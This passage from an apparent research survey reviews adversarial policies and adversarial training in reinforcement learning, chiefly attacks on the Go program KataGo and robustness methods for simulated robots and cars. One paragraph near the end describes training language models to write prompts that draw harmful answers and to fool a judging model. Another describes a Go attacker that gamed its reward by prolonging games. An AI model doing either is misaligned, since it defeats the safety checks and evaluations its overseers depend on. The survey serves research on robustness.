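The same figures are less precise as estimates of how much compute an attack needs. The 14% figure overstates the minimum, because an earlier version of the cyclic attacker won 94% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits after using only 7.6%. With 4.7%, it won 65% of games. Much of the compute also went to running KataGo's own search, and the attacker played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had.

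For the robots, the figure of under 3% probably understates how much training the attack took. It covers one run, but Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers from different random starts and reported the best one in their main comparison. Together, the five runs took between 7% and 15% as much training as a victim, which is still modest, though this excludes a search through 100 combinations of training settings.

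The cyclic attacker took about a hundred times as much compute to train as the passing one, so blocking the first attack seems to have made the next one require more compute. Most of that increase may have come from a change of target, since the passing attacker only had to beat KataGo without search, while the cyclic attacker trained against KataGo using as many as 131,072 visits.

### Attackers that see only part of the game

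The robot and Go attackers could observe everything that mattered in their games. Ma and colleagues asked whether an attack still works when the attacker often can't see its victims, as might happen with drones whose sensors have a limited range. Their main test was a chase in which the victims, a team of slow predators, tried to collide with faster prey controlled by the attacker.

The attack method SUB-PLAY divides the game by how many predators the prey can currently see. With three predators there are four cases, from none to all three, and the attacker trains a separate policy for each. During play, each prey counts the predators in view and uses the matching policy. Some cases are rare. In one setting the prey saw no predators only 4% of the time and all three 65% of the time, which left little experience for training the policy for seeing none. SUB-PLAY therefore shares experience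 between cases, most often between those that differ by only one predator.

The table gives results for two prey and three predators, when each predator had a one in four chance of being out of view.

| How the prey learned | Games in which predators caught prey | Collisions per game |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 90.0% | 12.6 |
| Self-play | 92.0% | 14.3 |
| One policy trained against the frozen predators | 78.2% | 7.8 |
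| SUB-PLAY | 57.9% | 3.1 |

When the attacker divided the game between separate policies without sharing, the predators caught prey in 83.0% of games, more than with a single policy. Sharing reduced this to 61.7%, and keeping the best version of each policy found during training reduced it to 57.9%. Ma and colleagues found that in the chase, with the prey's viewing range at its shortest, training a SUB-PLAY attacker took on average 2.39% as long as training its victims.

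It is less clear that these prey won without playing well. They mostly fled to the edge of the map at full speed and dodged whatever came near, which sounds like a sensible way to escape. Ma and colleagues also found that the attack worked when the prey could not see the predators, so it can't have depended on watching and manipulating them. The best evidence for a weakness specific to the victims comes from a test against predators that followed hand-written rules. Those predators caught SUB-PLAY's prey in 30.7% of games and the hand-written prey in 26.1%, so by this measure the escape strategy was no better in general.

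Ma and colleagues tried three defences. Five rounds of retraining the predators against new attackers did not stop the attack, and continuing to train the predators after deployment helped only a little. The third defence drew the predators' policy from a set. It changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3% when the attacker could train against every policy in the set. When the attacker had access to only one third of the policies, the effect ranged from a 43% reduction in the attack's effectiveness to a 10% increase. Keeping some policies secret may therefore help, but not reliably.

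### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has extended these attacks to games with partners and bystanders, where a low score is harder to interpret. In a cooperative game, an attacker playing the partner can ruin the result by doing nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this in a coin-collecting game, where an ordinary adversarial partner collected no coins and reduced every victim's reward to zero. The paper's method instead searches only for partners whose behaviour would make sense with some other teammate.

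In one cooperative task, a self-play policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with a partner found by this method. The policy relied on both players moving round each other clockwise, and the partner did not follow that convention. This failure is much more informative than one caused by sabotage, because a well-meaning stranger might cause it too. Results in the coin game also depended heavily on the attack. The self-play policy kept a reward of 0.96 against one version of the method and only 0.16 against another.

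*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers attacks through agents that belong to neither side. It also criticises earlier experiments in which the attacker took over one member of a cooperating team. Making one member act at random can greatly increase a team's failure rate, so those experiments need a random teammate as a control before anyone can attribute the damage to clever manipulation. Gleave and colleagues used random and motionless opponents as controls in the robot games.

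*When Actions Disappear* (2026) instead lets the attacker remove some of the victim's legal actions during play. In several versions of Leduc poker, removing well-chosen actions did more damage than removing random ones, from 2.2 times as much in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Extended training did not help the victims recover. This attack changes the rules for the victim, so even an equilibrium policy for the original game would have no guarantee against it. The results therefore do not measure how far self-play falls short of equilibrium.

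*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to the original experiments, in which exploiters were trained against the strongest policies from several two-player training methods. Almost all of those policies were harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player version of the task. But the exploiters eventually won more than half their games against every one of them, including policies trained with growing populations of opponents. The study concludes that none of the methods came close to an equilibrium. A win rate above 50% rules out an exact equilibrium if the game favours neither side, but how close a policy came depends on how far above 50% the exploiter's win rate was.

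## Adversarial training and its test on Go programs

A developer who has trained an exploiter can use it to repair the policy it beats. Adversarial training makes this a regular part of learning. The ideal result is a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}}\;V^{\pi,\alpha},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of adversaries that the developer allows. In a two-player zero-sum game where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every legal opponent, the solution is an equilibrium policy.

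Nobody can compute the inner minimum in a large game, so the developer uses the best adversary that a learning algorithm finds. Training therefore relies on an optimistic estimate of the learner's worst-case performance. The solution also gives no guarantee against adversaries outside $\mathcal{A}$.

Adversarial training takes two forms. In one, the adversary disturbs the learner's body or surroundings, for example by pushing a robot while it walks. In the other, the adversary is an opponent that plays the game under the same rules as the learner, like the exploiters that beat KataGo.

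### An adversary that pushes

Robots that learn in simulation often fail in the real world because the simulator gets some physical detail wrong, such as the weight of a part or the grip of the floor. A developer could vary every such detail during training, but would first have to list them all. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observed that an error in the physics acts like an unexpected force. If a floor has more friction than in the simulator, for example, the extra friction acts like a force pushing back on the robot's foot. A robot that can withstand well-chosen pushes should therefore cope with many errors that nobody listed.

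The adversary is a neural network that applies forces to fixed points on a simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or both feet of a walker. Its reward is the negative of the reward for the network that controls the robot. The two networks start with random weights and train in turns.

1. The robot learns for a number of updates while the adversary stays fixed.
2. The adversary learns for a number of updates while the robot stays fixed.
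3. The cycle repeats until training ends.

The developer also limits how hard the adversary can push. If the limit is zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is too high, the adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task, and learning becomes unstable. Between these extremes, a stronger adversary makes the robot concentrate on worse conditions within the possible range.

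The adversary learned pushes that made physical sense. In one task, a cart balances an upright pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole vertical, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath it. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task with adversarial training and 50 with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained robots kept more of their reward against these new adversaries. They also did better with a different robot mass or floor friction. This second test is better evidence of general robustness because no robot had trained with those changes, whereas the new adversaries could only push in ways that the adversarially trained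 robots had already faced.

The paper also claims that adversarial training improves performance when there is no disturbance. Average rewards over the 50 runs support this in four tasks, but results for the best single policies are mixed. The best adversarially trained policy scored 8% higher than the best ordinary one for the walker and 7% higher for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. For the hopper and a swimming robot, it scored about 1% lower.

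Later studies found the method less reliable. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested driving policies against a new adversary that disturbed their steering and acceleration. Policies trained with Pinto and colleagues' method earned about the same reward as ordinary ones. A policy did better and kept a failure rate of zero when its training adversary's reward was not the exact negative of the driver's. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes unstable training to adversaries that learn faster than the robot and push too aggressively. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports that training against one adversary protects fairly well against random noise, while training against a group protects better against a newly trained adversary.

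### Letting the attacker learn faster

Training in turns can also fail because the two sides keep undoing each other's progress, as they did in rock-paper-scissors when the learner trained against only its newest exploiter. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty et al., 2023) proposes a defence in which the attacker learns much faster than the learner. In its simplest version, the attacker computes a full best response to the current policy, the learner takes one small step to improve its score against that response, and the process repeats.

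The table shows this procedure in rock-paper-scissors. The learner starts with the rock-heavy policy. At each step, it takes 0.05 of probability from the action that loses to the attacker's reply and adds it to the action that beats that reply.

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability | Attacker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Paper |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Paper |
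| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Rock |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Paper |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Rock |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Paper |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Scissors |

At step 7 the learner returns to its policy from step 4, so it still cycles, but the three policies in the cycle are all close to equilibrium. Smaller steps would bring the learner closer.

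Computing a full best response before every step takes a lot of time, so Liu and colleagues also give a faster version. Both sides take one step at a time, but the attacker's steps are much larger. The learner changes slowly enough that the attacker's policy stays close to a best response.

For both versions, they prove that the learner's exploitability, averaged over the run, comes within any chosen margin $\delta$ of the lowest achievable value, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The bound is relative to the most robust policy overall, so it rules out the local equilibria in which self-play can get stuck. It applies to a policy drawn at random from the run, whereas the guarantee for fictitious play covers only the average of past policies. The last policy may still be more exploitable than the run's average.

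The proof makes assumptions that large games violate:

- Each policy has a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state, as in a lookup table. A neural network shares its weights across states, so a change that improves one position can spoil another.
- The number of steps may grow with the number of states. For Go, even slow polynomial growth would be far too much.
- Games must start often enough in all the states that matter. The proof uses a coefficient that compares how often play visits a state with how often games begin there. If every game begins on an empty board, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

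The less computationally demanding version also needs very small steps. The proof sets the attacker's step size in proportion to $\delta^4$ and the learner's in proportion to $\delta^8$. Halving the margin therefore makes the attacker's steps 16 times smaller and the learner's 256 times smaller.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence in Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game for which a program can compute exact best responses. Training with exact responses gave the lowest exploitability and varied least between runs. Training the attacker and defender at different speeds came close when the attacker learned fast enough, and beat training at equal speeds. In a simulated sumo game between robots, the researchers trained a new attacker against each finished policy. These attackers did worse against the policy trained at two speeds than against policies from equal-speed training, self-play or fictitious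 play. The researchers could not compute exact best responses in sumo, so this result depends on how strong the attackers were.

The defence seems to conflict with the claim in *Taming the Adversary* that fast adversaries make training unstable. The difference may be whether the learner can still improve. In Liu and colleagues' setting, the learner always gets information on which small change would help most against the attacker. If an adversary is so strong that it knocks a robot down every time, the robot gets no such information, because all its actions score equally badly.

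### Seeding KataGo's training with cyclic positions

Go is a much larger-scale test of the second form of adversarial training, and it favours the defender. The attacker can make only legal moves, and in a zero-sum game a policy can become robust without losing playing strength. KataGo's developers also knew exactly which weakness they had to fix, and a novice can learn to counter the cyclic attack.

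In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the researchers who tested the defence, explains that some of these positions came from the attacker's games and others from online players. KataGo played both sides from each position and learned from the results. This gives the network experience of positions that ordinary self-play almost never reaches, and needs no attacker during training. The share of games started this way later rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

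The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. The researchers then used the same method to continue training that attacker against the new networks. Tseng and colleagues report the results below. The compute column compares the compute used for all of an attacker's training, including what it inherited from earlier attackers, with the compute used to train the KataGo network it faced.

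| KataGo network | Visits | Attacker | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | First retrained cyclic | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Second retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Second retrained cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Third retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% |
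| May 2024 | 65,536 | Third retrained cyclic | 9% | 56% |

The 10% for the original attacker replaces an earlier estimate of 14%, because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's own training compute higher.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attacker and the second retrained attacker. By May, the second retrained attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift attacker, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, lost all 200 of its games against the May network. The third attacker still found another cyclic attack, with a larger and more elongated ring.

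Repeating this with an existing attacker is easier than the 9% figure suggests. The third attacker started from the first retrained one and needed 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The team stopped training it while it was still improving, because games against a KataGo that searches so much are slow to generate.

The rise from 47% to 75% at 4,096 visits doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat, since the attackers differ too. The second attacker was trained specifically against the December 2023 network, but at 65,536 visits it won only 27% of games against that network, while the third attacker won 35% with about a quarter as much additional training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the second attacker happened to settle on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

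The seeded positions had some effect. No retrained attacker matched the original's 97% win rate, and the second built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which may mean that fewer variants still worked. But a Go expert could carry out the new cyclic attacks by hand, as Kellin Pelrine had done with the original.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained the gift attacker starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings. They chose this starting point to encourage exploration, and the gift attacker found a different weakness.

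The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo offers two stones for capture, apparently to capture one in return, but the attacker has arranged the board so that superko forbids the return capture. One of the attacker's groups, which had been almost certain to be captured, then survives, and KataGo loses the game.

KataGo made this mistake even though it trained under superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The exchange would not have helped it even if the return capture had been legal. A human player would connect the stones instead of offering them. KataGo's developer later checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the weakness probably existed before the cyclic training began.

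Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs about 64 visits to be superhuman, so at 512 it is well above that level. However, the gift attack loses effectiveness faster than the cyclic attacks do as the number of visits rises, and the seeded positions fixed the weakness within months. The attack matters mainly because it shows that a defence aimed at rings gave no protection against an unrelated mistake.

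Training the attacker required changes to its reward as well as compute. At one stage, it learned to prolong games with repeated captures, and 59% of games reached the limit of 900 moves, when the training program scored the board as it stood. The team began to count these games as losses, which reduced the share to 22%, and then made the penalty worse than any normal loss, which reduced it to zero.

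### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added positions only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a defender could exhaust the possible attacks by searching for them itself. They started with the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, then alternated between training the victim against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new victim. Each new victim and attacker continued training from its previous version.

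The victim played 18% of its training games against the attacker, but these games supplied only about 10% of its training data because they contributed only the victim's moves, while self-play games contributed moves from both sides. Preliminary trials had suggested that with this share the victim would learn the defence quickly without losing much of its ordinary strength.

Using 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained with, but rarely 100%. After nine rounds, the team trained a ninth attacker against the final victim. It also trained two attackers that, like an outsider's attacker, had never played the intermediate victims. One started from the early version without rings. The team named it "atari", the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. The other started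 from the original cyclic attacker and passes on its first few moves.

| Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Ninth-round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Atari | 512 | Under 5% | 81% |
| Atari | 4,096 | Under 5% | 4% |
| Passing first | 512 | 9% | 91% |
| Passing first | 4,096 | 9% | 5% |

The defence clearly helped when the victim searched a lot. At 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo lost 97% of games to the original attacker, while the final victim lost 59% to an attacker with more than three times as much training. The two outside attackers won almost no games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help them. With less search, the final victim was no harder to attack than the undefended KataGo. The atari attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original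 attacker needed to do the same against the undefended KataGo.

Every attacker in the nine rounds captured a ring, as did both outside attackers. The attacks differed mainly in the group that the attacker placed inside the ring, which was very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds and a compact diamond in the ninth. A person would see all of these as the same trick. A player who notices the danger can capture the inner group before losing the ring, and an amateur would find the right move virtually every time. The victims seem to have learned to handle each variant without learning what the variants have in common, so they fail the test of human robustness.

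The intermediate rounds also show how a weak attacker can make a defence look stronger than it is. The victims from rounds five, six and eight held up well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the ninth attacker beat all the earlier victims, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attackers in those three rounds had probably got stuck improving a poor version of the attack, and that their victims were no more robust than the last one.

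The final victim also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of games against the undefended KataGo it had started from, with 4,096 visits each. Some of this loss of strength may have come from other changes, as the team trained the victim under one set of rules and switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play. The defence in this experiment reduced strength without making the program robust, although in principle robustness and strength need not conflict in Go.

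### Whether the network's design is to blame

The cyclic attack worked against several Go programs built by different groups, so their weakness probably has a common cause. One candidate is the convolutional network, which the open-source programs use and the closed-source ones probably do too. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a large ring has to pass through many layers. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups.

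To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which every point on the board can use information from every other point within a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play, without games from convolutional programs. It won two of three games against professionals, and the team estimates on its web page *Vision transformer* that the program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

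A retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of games against the transformer-based Go program at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which normally loses to amateurs and had never trained against this program, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. The weakness therefore does not require convolution, though convolution may make it worse.

The 78% is weaker evidence about how much compute an attacker needs to beat the program. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, under 3% as much as the undefended KataGo. Its attacker had 4.7 times as much training as the transformer in total, and the portion added after the original cyclic attack took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's training. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper transformer with more training might do better.

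*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result for ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. ResTNet and a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks each played the original cyclic attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. ResTNet lost 23.9% of its games, compared with 70.4% for the convolutional network.

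ResTNet's advantage may come partly from general strength, since it also won more games against ordinary KataGo networks (60.9% compared with 53.6%). That gap is much smaller than the one against the attacker, so the design probably helped with rings specifically. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against ResTNet, and KataGo's seeded networks also defended well against a fixed attacker before losing to retrained ones.

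ResTNet's judgement of rings was also far from reliable. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict the owner of each point at the end of the game, with 1 for black and −1 for white. In games with rings, the mean squared error fell from 2.58 for the other network to 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0 for every point, which favours neither player, would give an error of 1.

Convolution is not the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining explanation, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore these positions. The ResTNet experiment complicates that explanation. To save compute, Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, yet the convolutional one lost most of its games from positions with rings. A simpler explanation that fits both results is that large rings are rare in the training games, whether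 programs or humans played them. However, the comparison is loose because the networks trained on human games were small and started from positions in which they were already in danger.

### What attack and defence cost

Adversarial training works quickly against an attack that doesn't change. In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues spent 282 GPU-days training the victims and 5,114 training the attackers, about 18 times as much. The ratio is about 15 without the ninth attacker, which served only as a test. In the fourth round, the attacker took 1,195 GPU-days to train and the victim took 8.

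The figures partly reflect the fact that the team was still learning how to train attackers. The researchers think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by first training the attacker against the final version of that round's victim, with the victim using very little search. Even with that saving, the attacks would have used far more compute than the defences.

*Beyond the Board* reports that finding new attacks on a defended program also took more training compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. The comparison depends on the attacker's starting point, though, since an outsider can download an earlier attacking program and continue training it.

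Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, although the ratio of 18 to 1 might seem to favour defenders. A defender has to find attacks before it can train against them, and an outsider needs only one working attack that the defender did not anticipate. The eight rounds of attack and nine rounds of defence that produced the final victim took 4,391 GPU-days, not counting the original attacker. The atari attacker then beat that victim at 512 visits after 1,401 GPU-days.

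The stronger version of Liu and colleagues' defence is also computationally infeasible in Go, because it would require a full best response before every small update of the victim. Even the imperfect attackers here took hundreds of GPU-days each to train.

Tseng and colleagues see two ways to improve adversarial training: finding attacks with less compute, so that a victim can train against many more of them, and making victims learn more from each attack, so that training against a few rings protects them against the rest. They also suggest updating the victim during deployment as it meets new opponents. This would stop attackers from training against a fixed target, but a developer could no longer test a policy once and rely on the result.

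### Later versions of KataGo and language models

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked from KataGo's main training run dates from May 2024. Stronger networks with a larger design were released that month, but the researchers did not attack them because their modified copy of KataGo could not run them without further work. KataGo's website announced version 1.16.0 in April 2025, and training was still continuing according to the notes for version 1.16.5. The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits therefore may not apply to current networks. Further ordinary training alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness, since it survived in every network the researchers tested, but additional seeded positions may have made new attacks harder to find.

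In 2025 and 2026, researchers also trained language models against each other, with one learning to write prompts that draw harmful answers and the other learning to resist them. Unlike Go, this contest has no rules that settle who won. Another model usually has to judge whether an answer is harmful, so the attacker may learn to fool the judge instead of the defender. The defender could avoid every loss by refusing all requests, so training also has to reward useful answers to ordinary questions. If the attacker keeps using variants of a few tricks, the defender may learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to other tricks. As in Go, a convincing test would be to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it.

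## Ensembles of opponents and of policies

In the nine-round Go experiment, each victim trained against one attacker at a time and learned to handle little more than the attack it faced. Training against several attackers at once might teach a victim to handle a wider range of attacks. A developer could also give the finished agent several policies and have it pick one at random before each game, so that an attacker can't prepare for a single fixed target.

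Researchers use the term "ensemble" for both a group of opponents and a group of policies. A developer trains one policy against an ensemble of opponents, also called a population, and can discard the opponents afterwards. An ensemble of policies stays in use when the agent plays. It is easier to analyse because its exploitability has a simple upper bound.

### How exploitable a mixture can be

Suppose an agent draws policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$ at the start of a game and keeps it until the end. The opponent may know all the policies and probabilities, but doesn't see the result of the draw. Against any opponent $\alpha$, the agent's average score is then the weighted average $\sum_i w_i V^{\pi_i,\alpha}$ of its members' scores. In a two-player zero-sum game with value $v$, its exploitability is

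$$v-\min_{\alpha}\sum_i w_i V^{\pi_i,\alpha}\;\le\; v-\sum_i w_i\min_{\alpha}V^{\pi_i,\alpha}\;=\;\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{expl}(\pi_i).$$

An opponent facing a mixture of policies has to do well against all the members at once. If each member instead meets its own worst opponent, the agent's average score can't be higher. The mixture is therefore at most as exploitable as its members are on average. *ApproxED* (2023) proves the underlying property, that exploitability is convex, for two-player matrix games whose payoffs always add up to the same number.

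Rock-paper-scissors shows how much mixing can help. Three policies, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, each have an exploitability of 1, so the bound is also 1. But an agent that draws one of the three with equal probability before every round plays the equilibrium and has an exploitability of 0, because a different reply exploits each member and no reply does well against all three.

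Now take three policies that all play rock too often.

| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Paper | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Paper | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Paper | 0.20 |
| Equal mixture | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Paper | 0.25 |

The mixture's exploitability equals the average of its members', as happens whenever a single reply is a best response to every member. The agent would do better to play C all the time. The bound allows for this because it compares the mixture with its average member, not its best one.

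Choosing at random among several Go programs would probably hinder the trained cyclic attacker, which rarely beat programs other than KataGo. But human players have adapted the cyclic attack to several of those other programs.

How long the agent keeps the policy it draws also matters. If the agent with three pure policies draws once for a match of ten rounds, its opponent sees the choice in the first round and wins the other nine, for an average of 0.9 a round. The bound of 1 still holds, because it covers opponents that adapt as they play. In a long game such as Go, an opponent might recognise a policy from its early moves in time to exploit it.

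### Policy ensembles in particle games

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained policy ensembles for simple games in which discs move around a plane. They worried that an agent can become strong by overfitting to its competitors and then fail when those competitors change strategy.

Their method gives each agent $K$ separate networks, called sub-policies, and draws one at random for each episode. Training maximises the agent's average reward over these draws. Each sub-policy has its own store of experience and learns only from the episodes in which it was used. During training, another network, called a critic, estimates future reward from what all the agents observe and do. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that this training method is no longer widely used, although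 many later methods have adopted its shared critic.

Lowe and colleagues then tested agents with ensembles against agents with a single policy, over 1,000 trials per game. In keep-away and physical deception, one side tries to reach a target landmark, and an adversary tries to occupy it without knowing which landmark it is. In predator-prey, the adversary is the prey, so fewer collisions are better for it. The ensembles had three sub-policies in keep-away and two in predator-prey.

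| Game and measure | Both sides single | Only the adversary has an ensemble | Only the other side has an ensemble | Both have ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away: frames with the adversary on the target | 7.94 | 8.35 | 7.74 | 8.11 |
| Physical deception: frames with the adversary on the target | 4.25 | 5.55 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Predator-prey: collisions | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.170 |

In every comparison, the side that switched to an ensemble did better. Against a single policy, the gains ranged from 3% for the agents in keep-away to 38% for the prey.

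These results don't show how exploitable the ensembles are, because Lowe and colleagues did not train new opponents against them. Their experiment also combines ensembles of opponents with ensembles of policies. When both sides train with sub-policies, each sub-policy practises against several opponents, so it may have become stronger on its own. Testing each sub-policy separately would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing among them at random. The training objective also doesn't reward sub-policies for differing from one another, so they could share a weakness, like the three rock-heavy policies.

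### Populations of adversaries that push

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) make the first detailed case for an ensemble of opponents. They consider adversarial training in which an adversary disturbs a robot's movements, and argue that a single adversary can make the robot less robust. They imagine a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on one direction, the robot learns to lean that way.

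A robot trained in only one wind can do badly in others. Let the wind $w$ be +1 from the north, 0 when the air is still, and −1 from the south. Let $u$ be how far the robot leans toward the north, and let the penalty be $(u-w)^2$. A robot trained only in north wind learns $u=1$, which gives a penalty of 0 in that wind, 1 in still air and 4 in south wind. If half the training episodes have north wind and half have south wind, the average penalty is $u^2+1$, so the robot learns to stay upright ($u=0$) and its penalty is never more than 1.

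The method initializes a population of adversary networks with different random weights and draws one for each episode. The adversary adds an action to the robot's, limited to a quarter of the robot's maximum, and learns only from the episodes in which it took part. If the robot overfits to one adversary, another should be able to exploit that weakness.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained each version ten times and tested the robots with eight unfamiliar combinations of friction values. They also compared training against adversaries with domain randomisation, which varies friction and mass at random during training. The table gives the average rewards on these tests.

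| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population of adversaries clearly helped the hopper and moderately helped the half-cheetah. For the ant, three adversaries were only 2% better than one, and five were no better. Domain randomisation did best on two robots but failed on the half-cheetah, where the policy learned to do well at low friction but earned less reward elsewhere.

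In a second test, the researchers paired each robot with adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against the others. Robots trained with three did well against nearly all the adversaries.

That contrast probably overstates the benefit. All versions had the same total number of training steps, so each adversary in a group of three had only about a third of the practice and may have been weaker. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but point to the friction tests as separate evidence of robustness. They also averaged the robot's reward over all three adversaries from a run, which could hide one that did serious damage, and they did not train new adversaries against the finished robots.

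It is also unclear why several adversaries help. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a population may approximate the randomised adversary that an equilibrium can require. A larger group may instead help only because it is more likely to contain one strong adversary, in which case variety would matter less.

### A driving policy with up to 50 adversaries

In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained new adversaries against each finished policy. The policy controls a car following another on a simulated motorway, and it first learned by imitating the simulator's standard driver. An adversary drives the car in front and tries to cause a collision. The researchers limited the adversary's speed and braking so that the following car could always avoid a crash, so every collision counts as the policy's mistake.

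They then trained the policy and its adversaries together for a total of 2,500 episodes, using between 1 and 50 adversaries. To preserve ordinary driving, they added a penalty for departing from the original policy's behavior. They tested each finished policy by training five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes and counting collisions. The last column gives the average number of collisions per adversary.

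| Training adversaries | Average gap to the car in front in ordinary driving | Collisions with new adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 2.0 seconds | 800 |
| One fixed, without the penalty | 21.1 seconds | 0 |
| One fixed | 3.3 seconds | 2,490 |
| One that keeps learning | 2.0 seconds | 1,150 |
| 5 | 2.0 seconds | 456 |
| 10 | 2.0 seconds | 224 |
| 25 | 2.0 seconds | 78 |
| 50 | 2.0 seconds | 320 |

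Robustness figures should be reported with a measure of ordinary performance, as the second row shows. The policy in that row never crashed, but only because it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car it was supposed to follow. With the penalty, the policy that faced one fixed adversary crashed in nearly every test episode and had 55 collisions in ordinary driving.

Training a driving policy against one adversary that kept learning made it easier to attack than the original policy, while training against 25 adversaries cut collisions by 90%. A new adversary needed an average of 1,146 episodes to cause its first collision with the policy trained against 25, compared with 245 for the original policy and 16 for the policy trained against one. This is good evidence that several adversaries protect better than one in this task. It is weaker evidence about larger games, because the policy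 controls only the accelerator and brake, and observes only its speed, its speed relative to the car in front and the gap between them.

### Laser Tag: longer resistance at a high price

Czempin and Gleave tested populations in two-player zero-sum games, always using new exploiters. For each setting, they trained five victims for 25 million steps each, and three exploiters against each victim for 50 million steps each.

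Their first game was Laser Tag, in which each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to each side and 2 behind. The researchers made it zero-sum by taking a point from the tagged player whenever the other player scored.

An exploiter needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start winning against victims trained by self-play, which is less than 60% of the victim's own training. However, the victims differed widely, and some resisted attack.

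Czempin and Gleave then trained victims against 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Exploiters generally took longer to beat victims from larger populations, although the results were noisy and the differences shrank as the populations grew. They report that an exploiter facing a victim from the population of 80 needed "almost double the timesteps as the self-play victim". That could mean just under 50 million steps, nearly twice the 25 million for which the self-play victim trained, or just under 30 million, nearly twice the number needed to beat it.

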